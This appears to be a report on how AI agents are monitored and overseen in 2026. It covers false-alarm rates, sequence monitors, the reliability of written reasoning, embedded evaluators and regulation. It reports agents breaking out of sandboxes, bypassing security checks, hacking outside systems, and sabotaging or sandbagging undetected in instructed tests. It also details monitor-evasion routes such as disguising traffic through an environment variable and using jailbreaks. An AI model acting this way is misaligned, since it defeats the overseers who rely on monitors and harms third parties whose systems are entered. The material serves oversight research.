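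The upper limit of Irregular's estimate is one incident in 10,000 runs, or 100 bad runs in a million. A monitor that catches 95% of bad runs would find 95. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 runs, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be true. If the tester cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and roughly half of all alarms would be true.

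Suppose a share *p* of runs is bad, and the monitor catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. The share of alarms that are true is then *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When bad runs are very rare, this reaches one half only if *f* is about as small as *sp*, so the rate of false flags has to be about as low as the rate of incidents. A better catch rate hardly helps. If the monitor in the first example caught all 100 bad runs, there would still be 10,000 false alarms alongside the 100 true ones.

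Checking 10,000 false alarms at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every true one also come to expect the next alarm to be false. Anthropic's reviewers had already dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments.

Hacking tests make this much harder because every successful run contains legitimate attacks. Irregular complained that existing tools flag most of those too. Such a monitor would raise an alarm on nearly every successful run, so its alarms would give the tester almost no information.

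Long runs add to the difficulty, because a monitor that checks each action has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one action in 10,000, the chance of at least one false flag in a run of 1,900 actions is 1 − 0.9999¹⁹⁰⁰, or about 17%. Reducing that chance to 0.01% would require a monitor that wrongly flags only about one action in 19 million. These figures assume that errors are independent, but in practice they probably cluster in a few strange runs, which would make the real requirement less strict.

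One remedy is to flag behavior that doesn't occur in legitimate runs. Every hacking run contains attacks, but no run in a sealed sandbox should contact the internet, so a simple rule on network traffic would have caught all of the Irregular break-ins with few false alarms. This works only if the environment is meant to be offline. In the British test, the agents had permission to go online, so a monitor would have had to judge which websites they were allowed to interact with.

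Another is to have a second monitor check the first one's alarms. If the second monitor wrongly confirms only 1% of the false alarms, the overall false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. If it also confirms 95% of the true alarms, about 90 of the 100 bad runs still reach a person. But this calculation assumes that the monitors make mistakes independently, and two AI models reading the same reasoning may well be misled by the same false explanation.

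False alarms are also easier for a single tester to handle. In a round of 5,000 runs, a 1% false-flag rate produces about 50 false alarms, which a small team could check in a day or two. The tester could also end all 50 runs automatically and repeat them. But a monitor is most likely to stop the most aggressive runs, so discarding them could make the model look less capable than it is.

### Monitoring whole sequences

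Some failures appear only over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use by staff, it behaved in ways that the company's tests had not revealed. In one exercise, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, although the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then submitted the results publicly.

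In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions and got around a security check that blocked it. Each step could have looked acceptable by itself. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to assess where a sequence of actions is leading, as well as whether the next action is allowed. It paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue.

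To test it, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, but OpenAI published no rates. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, which is debatable. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, which did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access, and by July had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks of use.

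### Customers' agents and privacy

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it extended this kind of monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools, "with significant compute cost" (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The system reads the agent's reasoning and actions along with the rest of the conversation, and looks for actions the user did not ask for, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes.

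If a monitor detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. Some products let the user read an explanation and decide whether to resume. That may work well for a programmer who knows what the agent should be doing, but a user who mainly wants the job finished may resume it too readily. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams, who are more likely to know what the agent was allowed to do.

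The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not hold each action for approval. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss misbehaviour and that harm can occur before it intervenes. In some products, the monitor can raise an alert but can't connect separate requests into one sequence or pause the work.

To monitor a customer's agent, the developer has to process the customer's code, documents and messages. OpenAI says it still honours its agreements not to keep some customers' data, so it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. Not keeping the data protects confidentiality, but it makes wrong decisions harder to challenge and incidents harder to reconstruct.

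Tests on invented companies raise few privacy concerns unless an agent escapes the test environment. The transcript of the Opus 4.7 attack also contains its victims' data. Investigators need that transcript as evidence, but the tester should restrict who can read it and remove personal details from any copy it shares.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted

A model's written reasoning can show what it intends to do before it acts. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, co-wrote a paper that called this reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo's coverage of Astra's release. The reasoning has since become a less dependable means of oversight.

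In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared monitors that could see only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. For monitors that saw only the reasoning, Astra's was generally less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because Astra writes less and leaves out more of the relevant evidence. Monitors that saw both also did worse with Astra for most output lengths. Monitors that saw only the actions did better with Astra, in one test because it was worse at hiding what it had done.

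Astra can also control how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems to solve and told them what form their reasoning should take, such as using only lower-case letters. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied about 61% of the time, compared with about 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 2% for GPT-5.5. A model with this ability could in principle also tailor its reasoning to a monitor.

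When OpenAI's testers told Astra to commit sabotage in secret, it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting past monitors that had access only to its reasoning. A specialised monitor with a full view caught nearly all the sabotage. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to page the security team. These results show what Astra can do when instructed, not that it tries to hide things in normal use. OpenAI found no sign that it can conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

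Losing access to a model's reasoning may not matter much for detecting break-ins like those of 2026. An attack on an outside system is visible in the commands and network traffic, and in the Mythos 5 case the reasoning made detection worse. The loss is more serious for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, because a model that does this looks just like one that lacks those abilities. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in this way, Astra could do so without being detected, even by monitors built to look for it. A developer that relied on such a score might release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

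The cause of the decline is unclear. One known danger is training that rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. Anthropic discovered by the spring that it had accidentally done this in a fraction of its training runs, and changed its software to make the mistake less likely. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra. It is also quite confident that changes to the model's architecture do not explain why Astra controls its reasoning better.

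Outside experts are more concerned about what comes next. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Several safety researchers told the magazine they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI has said it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well, but it did not name the limit. As one alternative, it is studying closer monitoring of activations, which would not depend on what the model writes.

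### Delay and cost

OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, though this varies widely. If costs rise in proportion to computing, monitoring would add about $34 to GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 median run on AISI's practice network, or about $5,000 to 150 runs. OpenAI has said it will not pass monitoring costs directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

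Introducing the system was more disruptive than running it might suggest. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it expanded monitoring and strengthened network controls. It later reported that it had held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

Checking each action before it runs also slows the agent down. If each check takes two seconds, 1,900 actions would take about an hour longer. That delay is small in a test that lasts at least ten hours, so testers have little reason to use a monitor that only reviews actions after they run. A customer waiting for an answer would notice the delay more.

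Small testers would probably find it hardest to pay for the person who responds to the monitor's alerts. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs, which is a heavy burden for an organisation as small as Apollo Research. A tester of that size needs a monitor that stops the run automatically, so that staff can investigate in the morning.

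## Placing outside evaluators inside the companies

Most of what outsiders know about how well these monitors work comes from the companies that built them. A tester who uses a model through an API can measure what the model does, but can't see whether the developer monitors its own agents, what those agents are permitted to access, or who responds to alerts. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees who do comparable work.

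*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, makes a detailed case for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Its best evidence is the first trial, in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The system covered only traffic it recognised as coming from Claude Code, so an agent could avoid the monitor by changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it runs) to disguise its traffic. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found that the system missed all subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, and Anthropic fixed this second flaw within a day. Both flaws were in the software around the model, so testing the model through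 an API would not have revealed them.

### What the evaluators would examine

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to cover at least three areas: how the developer monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned.

Evaluators would check which activity a company's monitors cover, how accurate the monitors are and what happens after an alarm. Coverage can be high overall and still have a serious gap. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. In METR's trial, basic jailbreaks (wordings that get a model past its restrictions) reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors, even when METR had warned the monitor about the attack. The trial does not seem to have covered how alarms are handled.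 This needs outside attention because Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated its human review and sometimes changes its filters without measuring how many true alarms they discard.

Permissions and security controls limit the damage when a monitor misses something. Evaluators could try to break out of the developer's own sandboxes and check whether an agent can obtain passwords, computing power or data that its task doesn't require. Charnock and colleagues knew of no one who had tried such a review. METR and Redwood Research did something close to it at OpenAI in the summer, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

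Alignment is the most demanding area to evaluate. Evaluators would test snapshots from throughout a training run, because a model can develop a bad habit midway and then stop writing about it, which hides the habit. During one phase of OpenAI's o3 training, for instance, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A tester who receives only the finished model can't see such a change. Evaluators would also judge whether today's alignment methods will still work on models three, six and twelve months from now. This takes expertise comparable to that of the developer's senior researchers, which few outside organisations have.

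### Seven choices to settle beforehand

The table gives the questions that Charnock and colleagues think a developer and an evaluator should settle before the work begins.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Agent monitoring, agent permissions, model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work; the developer gives reasons for any refusal |
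| How long to stay | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When to assess | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with a targeted investigation after a serious incident or major change |
| Which terms to agree | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All four, in advance |
| What to publish | Nothing, a notice, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
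| Where to take serious concerns | No set route, a safety executive, the board, a government body | A named safety executive, then the board; later also a government body if both fail |

Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because a developer's internal systems change quickly and findings soon go out of date. It is also hard to predict how long a review will take. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. But evaluators who stay for a long time may become too friendly with the people they assess. To counter this, colleagues outside the company could review their findings from time to time.

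Where a continuous presence isn't possible yet, the paper recommends regular reviews, with follow-ups after major events. Surprise visits are normal in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene, but the paper does not recommend them because vetting and equipping the evaluators takes preparation. This seems a real loss, since a developer that knows the date of a review can tidy its documents and coach its staff.

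### How the arrangements compare

The terms have varied widely, even between two projects that METR and Redwood did at OpenAI in the same summer. One was a trial review of OpenAI's monitoring, and the other was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

| Arrangement (2026) | Length | Access | Payment | Right to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | Three weeks, one person | Part of the agent monitoring and security systems | None | Public account; full report to Anthropic | Some details removed |
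| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring trial | 21 July to 11 August, one person each | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | None to METR; Redwood not stated | Broad summary only | OpenAI could redact; evaluators could not disclose it |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, attack investigation | Six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages; no queries to the model involved | None to METR; Redwood not stated | Detailed report | Any non-public information beyond the agreed description of scope and terms |
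| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | Training and computing data, results of unreleased models, interviews | None | Public report with METR's conclusions | Any non-public information; most of the key evidence removed |
| METR's team of six at Anthropic, from October | Ongoing | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | None | No company veto | Narrow categories; METR may dispute them publicly |
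| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | Apollo: four months; others not stated | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | None to METR; others not stated | Apollo: two reports | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence |

The most useful reports may not be public. After the first trial, METR gave Anthropic its full 26-page report and gave some of METR's own staff a redacted version, according to a summary on the website 4o4-ai. OpenAI received 61 pages after the summer trial, in which the evaluators found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

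Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish, Reuters reported in October. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and on 15 October it announced a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and don't need approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, where its six employees have company laptops, desks and access to internal systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues in alignment.

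### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

A month earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum had published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such arrangements credible. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce. Evaluators have an interest in better terms, but the letter is still a useful standard because its requests are specific.

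It calls for evaluators that the developer neither owns nor governs, that do no other significant business with it, and whose payment doesn't depend on their findings. METR appears to meet these conditions, since it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their models. It has also criticised its hosts in public. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

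Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, is a less clear case. It will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining suggests some independence, but an assessor that its host may want to buy has a reason to stay on good terms with it. In every arrangement so far, the developer has also chosen its assessors.

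The letter calls for several organisations with different expertise at each developer, and OpenAI comes closer to this than Anthropic. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access than METR. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's work with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is at an early stage.

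The letter's proposed standard for openness is a short redaction process, limited to a few purposes such as protecting intellectual property or public safety, and direct communication with the developer's board. METR's October terms nearly meet this standard, though it is unclear whether its team can contact Anthropic's board directly. SecureBio's terms do not meet it because Anthropic can refuse publication. The summer trial at OpenAI did not meet it either, because readers could not learn whether OpenAI had removed anything.

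Evaluators should also have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues even if their findings are unwelcome. METR is more vulnerable to losing access to unreleased models than to losing funding. In August it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But a developer that hosts evaluators voluntarily can decline to renew the arrangement, and donors cannot replace that access.

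The letter's final request is for evaluators to have the same access as a highly privileged employee, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. Anthropic also excludes model architecture. Evaluators who can't see the architecture may struggle to explain why a monitor has become less reliable.

Access is also of limited use without enough people to use it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. US nuclear plants have as few as two resident inspectors each, but a reactor changes far more slowly than an AI company's systems. Computing power can only partly make up for a shortage of evaluators. METR and Redwood spent about $400,000 of API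 credits on the Hugging Face investigation, and the AI agents that did much of the work were often unreliable.

### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower and give each assessor a defined task.

Apollo Research has a team of six examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run and sample the model at different points. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again. Transluce will look for weaknesses in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training, according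 to ITPro.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem to have permission to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she asks readers to imagine an employee who may discuss company information only with approved colleagues. If someone who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

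Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs confirm it, Apollo can report the failure, subject to redaction. If the logs are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for a statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule guards against publishing rumours as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether undocumented information is published.

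OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Access limited to a few selected topics is not employee-like access, even if Ahmad is right about its depth. An employee can ask a colleague an awkward question without telling the company first. On any ordinary reading, this first phase does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, and notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. He still welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to accept outside assessors. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it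 could still widen the access.

### Security duties that come with access

Developers worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. The concern is reasonable because METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator in an open office may overhear plans unrelated to the assessment.

As a precaution, the developer can vet each member of the evaluation team before they arrive, much as a state must consent to each international nuclear inspector. It can also limit the team's access to what the task requires, log what they open, and seat them away from unrelated work.

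Other precautions limit what information leaves the developer's premises. In the summer trial at OpenAI, escorts accompanied the two researchers, whose OpenAI devices stayed on site. Developers can also ban off-site copies or have a lawyer review an evaluator's notes. These measures protect against theft as well as leaks by evaluators. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a small non-profit is probably easier to break into than the companies it assesses.

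In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar cooling-off period before an evaluator joins a competitor of the developer. Under a strict rule, an evaluator might be less likely to leak secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move directly to a rival. Requiring the same wait before an evaluator joins the developer itself would also reduce the temptation to write a favorable report in the hope of a job. But few people have the right skills, so long waits could make recruitment difficult.

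Each of these controls can also weaken an assessment. A developer that holds the evaluator's notes controls part of the evidence, and staff may say less with an escort in the room. A developer may also hesitate to let anyone write down its failures, because a court could order it to hand over the report. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. Evaluators can agree to warn the developer of such demands where the law allows, but they can't promise to keep a report from a court.

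### When secrecy protects the public and when it protects the company

METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows how much evidence a published assessment can leave out. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR had seen unreleased models and interviewed staff, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

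METR reported no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. Accepting that conclusion takes a lot of trust, because METR had little confidence in it and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, so other researchers can't check whether they would have read the evidence differently.

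Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

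This is a good argument for hiding a training technique, but a weaker one for hiding a measurement that shows how fast progress is without showing how to achieve it. Outsiders can't tell how much of each Anthropic removed. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial reason to keep the same material secret. Still, it did not suppress the embarrassing result. METR, which had also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

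A second evaluator could examine the secret evidence under the same restrictions as the first and say only whether it agrees. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators send a largely unredacted report to a government body if the company has failed to address particularly serious concerns. Anthropic could also release the evidence later, once competitors have little to learn from it.

McCandlish says the research study was separate from METR's embedded team, which works under the narrower redaction rules announced in October. Those rules should make it harder to remove so much evidence again, although architecture remains off limits. How narrow the rules are in practice won't be clear until METR and Anthropic disagree about a particular passage.

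## Who enforces the requirements

METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, which Anthropic could withdraw. Most of the new measures depend on this kind of consent, but a few are backed by sanctions. The table ranks the means of enforcement from weakest to strongest, by what can happen to an organisation that breaks the rules, and gives their status in early December 2026.

| Means | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach | Use so far |
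|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten practices of the US agencies (October 2026) | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing directly | None |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Federal agencies; developers may take part | National Security Agency (NSA) | Nothing for a developer | No penalty exists |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies, by promise only | An auditor each company hires, and its board | Bad publicity | First deadline is 31 December |
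| Refusal of access | Outside testers of one developer's models | The developer | The tester loses the model | Anthropic's pause in summer 2026 |
| State laws in New York (from 2027) and Illinois (audits from 2028) | Developers | State authorities | Fines in New York | Too early |
| US consumer protection law | Companies that deal with the public | Federal Trade Commission | A lawsuit | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |
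| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | European Commission | Fines; limits on access to the market | Requests for information |

### Guidance and an executive order

Nobody checks whether a company follows the agencies' ten practices, but the practices could still influence court cases. National Law Review predicts that they will become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and used its AI systems with reasonable care. It also predicts that the agencies' definitions of a control incident and a near miss will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and demands for evidence in lawsuits.

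Under those definitions, a control incident can involve a breach of implicit limits as well as explicit ones, so a tester could not avoid the definition by leaving the scope out of its prompt. But the agent must have acted without instructions, and the agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions. A break-in would therefore probably fall outside the definition if the agent was obeying a message that an outsider had hidden on a website.

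President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, before any of the incidents became public. It gives orders only to federal agencies. Section 3 gave them 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, who get it early to strengthen their defences.

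Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the framework, and one that offered none would face no penalty. The same section cannot be read as authorising compulsory licences or permits for new models. It also covers only what a model can do, so it would not have led anyone to inspect Irregular's network. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nevertheless sees the order as a framework with mandatory implications, because it sets up a substantial government system for reviewing models before release. A later administration could presumably make the review compulsory more quickly than if it started from nothing.

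The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none. Both changes would make the government's judgement more credible, but developers could still decline to take part.

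### The White House Accord

Companies promise more under the accord of 29 September. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company sets up technical controls and a team to check whether they work. An outside auditor or evaluator then checks the controls again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings. The controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Keeping this promise would have prevented the incidents of 2026.

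*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. They had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January as well.

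Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor for a frontier developer, unless the company already has one, as OpenAI arguably does with its four assessors. The accord specifies no common auditor or test method, and the signatories will work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. A company can therefore help write the standard, choose who applies it and have the result delivered to its own board. Reporting to the board may still be useful, because a board that receives a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

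### Losing access to the model

A developer can enforce its own rules on testers much faster, by withholding the model. In the summer, Anthropic halted outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then let them resume under its containment practices. For a contractor such as Irregular, losing access to a large customer's models is probably a greater threat than anything in government guidance.

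It is also a blunt sanction, because Anthropic's pause affected outside testers generally, including any that had done nothing wrong. While the pause lasted, Anthropic lost an independent check on what its new models could do. A developer could also use the same power to avoid an awkward test result.

No tester has comparable power over a developer. Anthropic wrote the prompts that wrongly told agents they were offline, but Irregular could hardly have suspended Anthropic for it. METR can criticise a developer publicly or stop working with it, but stopping would end the access that informs its criticism. Britain's AISI cannot force a developer to grant access either, and Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. Only a public authority with legal powers can examine a developer that refuses to cooperate.

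Contracts could fill part of the gap, but no developer appears to have published the terms on which outsiders run hacking tests for it. Anthropic's published practices do not specify who pays if an agent damages a third party's system. National Law Review advises companies to review their contracts with model developers, including the clauses on notice and indemnity. An indemnity clause determines which party bears a victim's loss. A single large claim could ruin a non-profit with a few dozen staff.

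Insurers could also enforce containment, since an insurer that would have to pay for a break-in has a reason to inspect the sandbox first. For now, insurers are unsure what they may exclude from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' outstanding requests for AI exclusions, and want government buyers to require frontier developers to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

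The law on liability is just as unsettled. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests hack someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The developer would then be liable even if a contractor it had hired left the connection open. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders of "unknown legal risks" from rogue agents, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*.

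Criminal law fits these cases poorly. Section 4 of the executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking statute generally requires intentional access, and an engineer who forgets to close a connection does not intend a break-in.

Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors and safety researchers a targeted safe harbour, meaning legal protection for work done in good faith. It would apply only to auditors who follow established best practices, and victims should still have someone to hold liable. If those practices included a connection check before each evaluation, a tester that skipped the check would lose its protection.

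### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. On 30 September it confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, which it had opened in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. NDTV Profit reports that the inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack did not prompt it.

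The safety incidents have since become a large part of the FTC's investigation. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that in October the FTC sent both companies subpoenas, which are binding demands for evidence. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath.

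NDTV Profit reports that the agency is also expected to examine METR, a tester. It is unclear whether the agency will examine Irregular, the tester in whose environments most of the known break-ins happened.

Consumer law applies to these incidents only indirectly, because most of the organisations that agents broke into were not the developers' customers. The FTC could argue that a developer misled its own customers if it advertised its models as safe while its tests were poorly contained. The FTC has also acted against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to secure consumers' data. Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of a real company's users, but a case against the developer would be less familiar because they were another company's users.

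As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). It does not appear to have brought a case over the incidents by early December. Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in October, but their suit concerns young people's safety and mental health.

### State laws

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, Google took roughly two months to publicly confirm its three break-ins after discovering them. But legislators wrote the Act with catastrophic harm in mind, so a model breaking in and reading a few hundred rows of data might not count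 as a serious incident.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. In California, two bills were introduced in 2025. SB 813 would let the state recognise private bodies that certify developers, and AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union has the heaviest penalties. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission's AI Office could engage with them only informally (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to compel them. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover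 of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. Refusing to cooperate with an inquiry can bring a fine by itself.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they were already on the market when the duties began. Models released in 2026 do not get this extra time.

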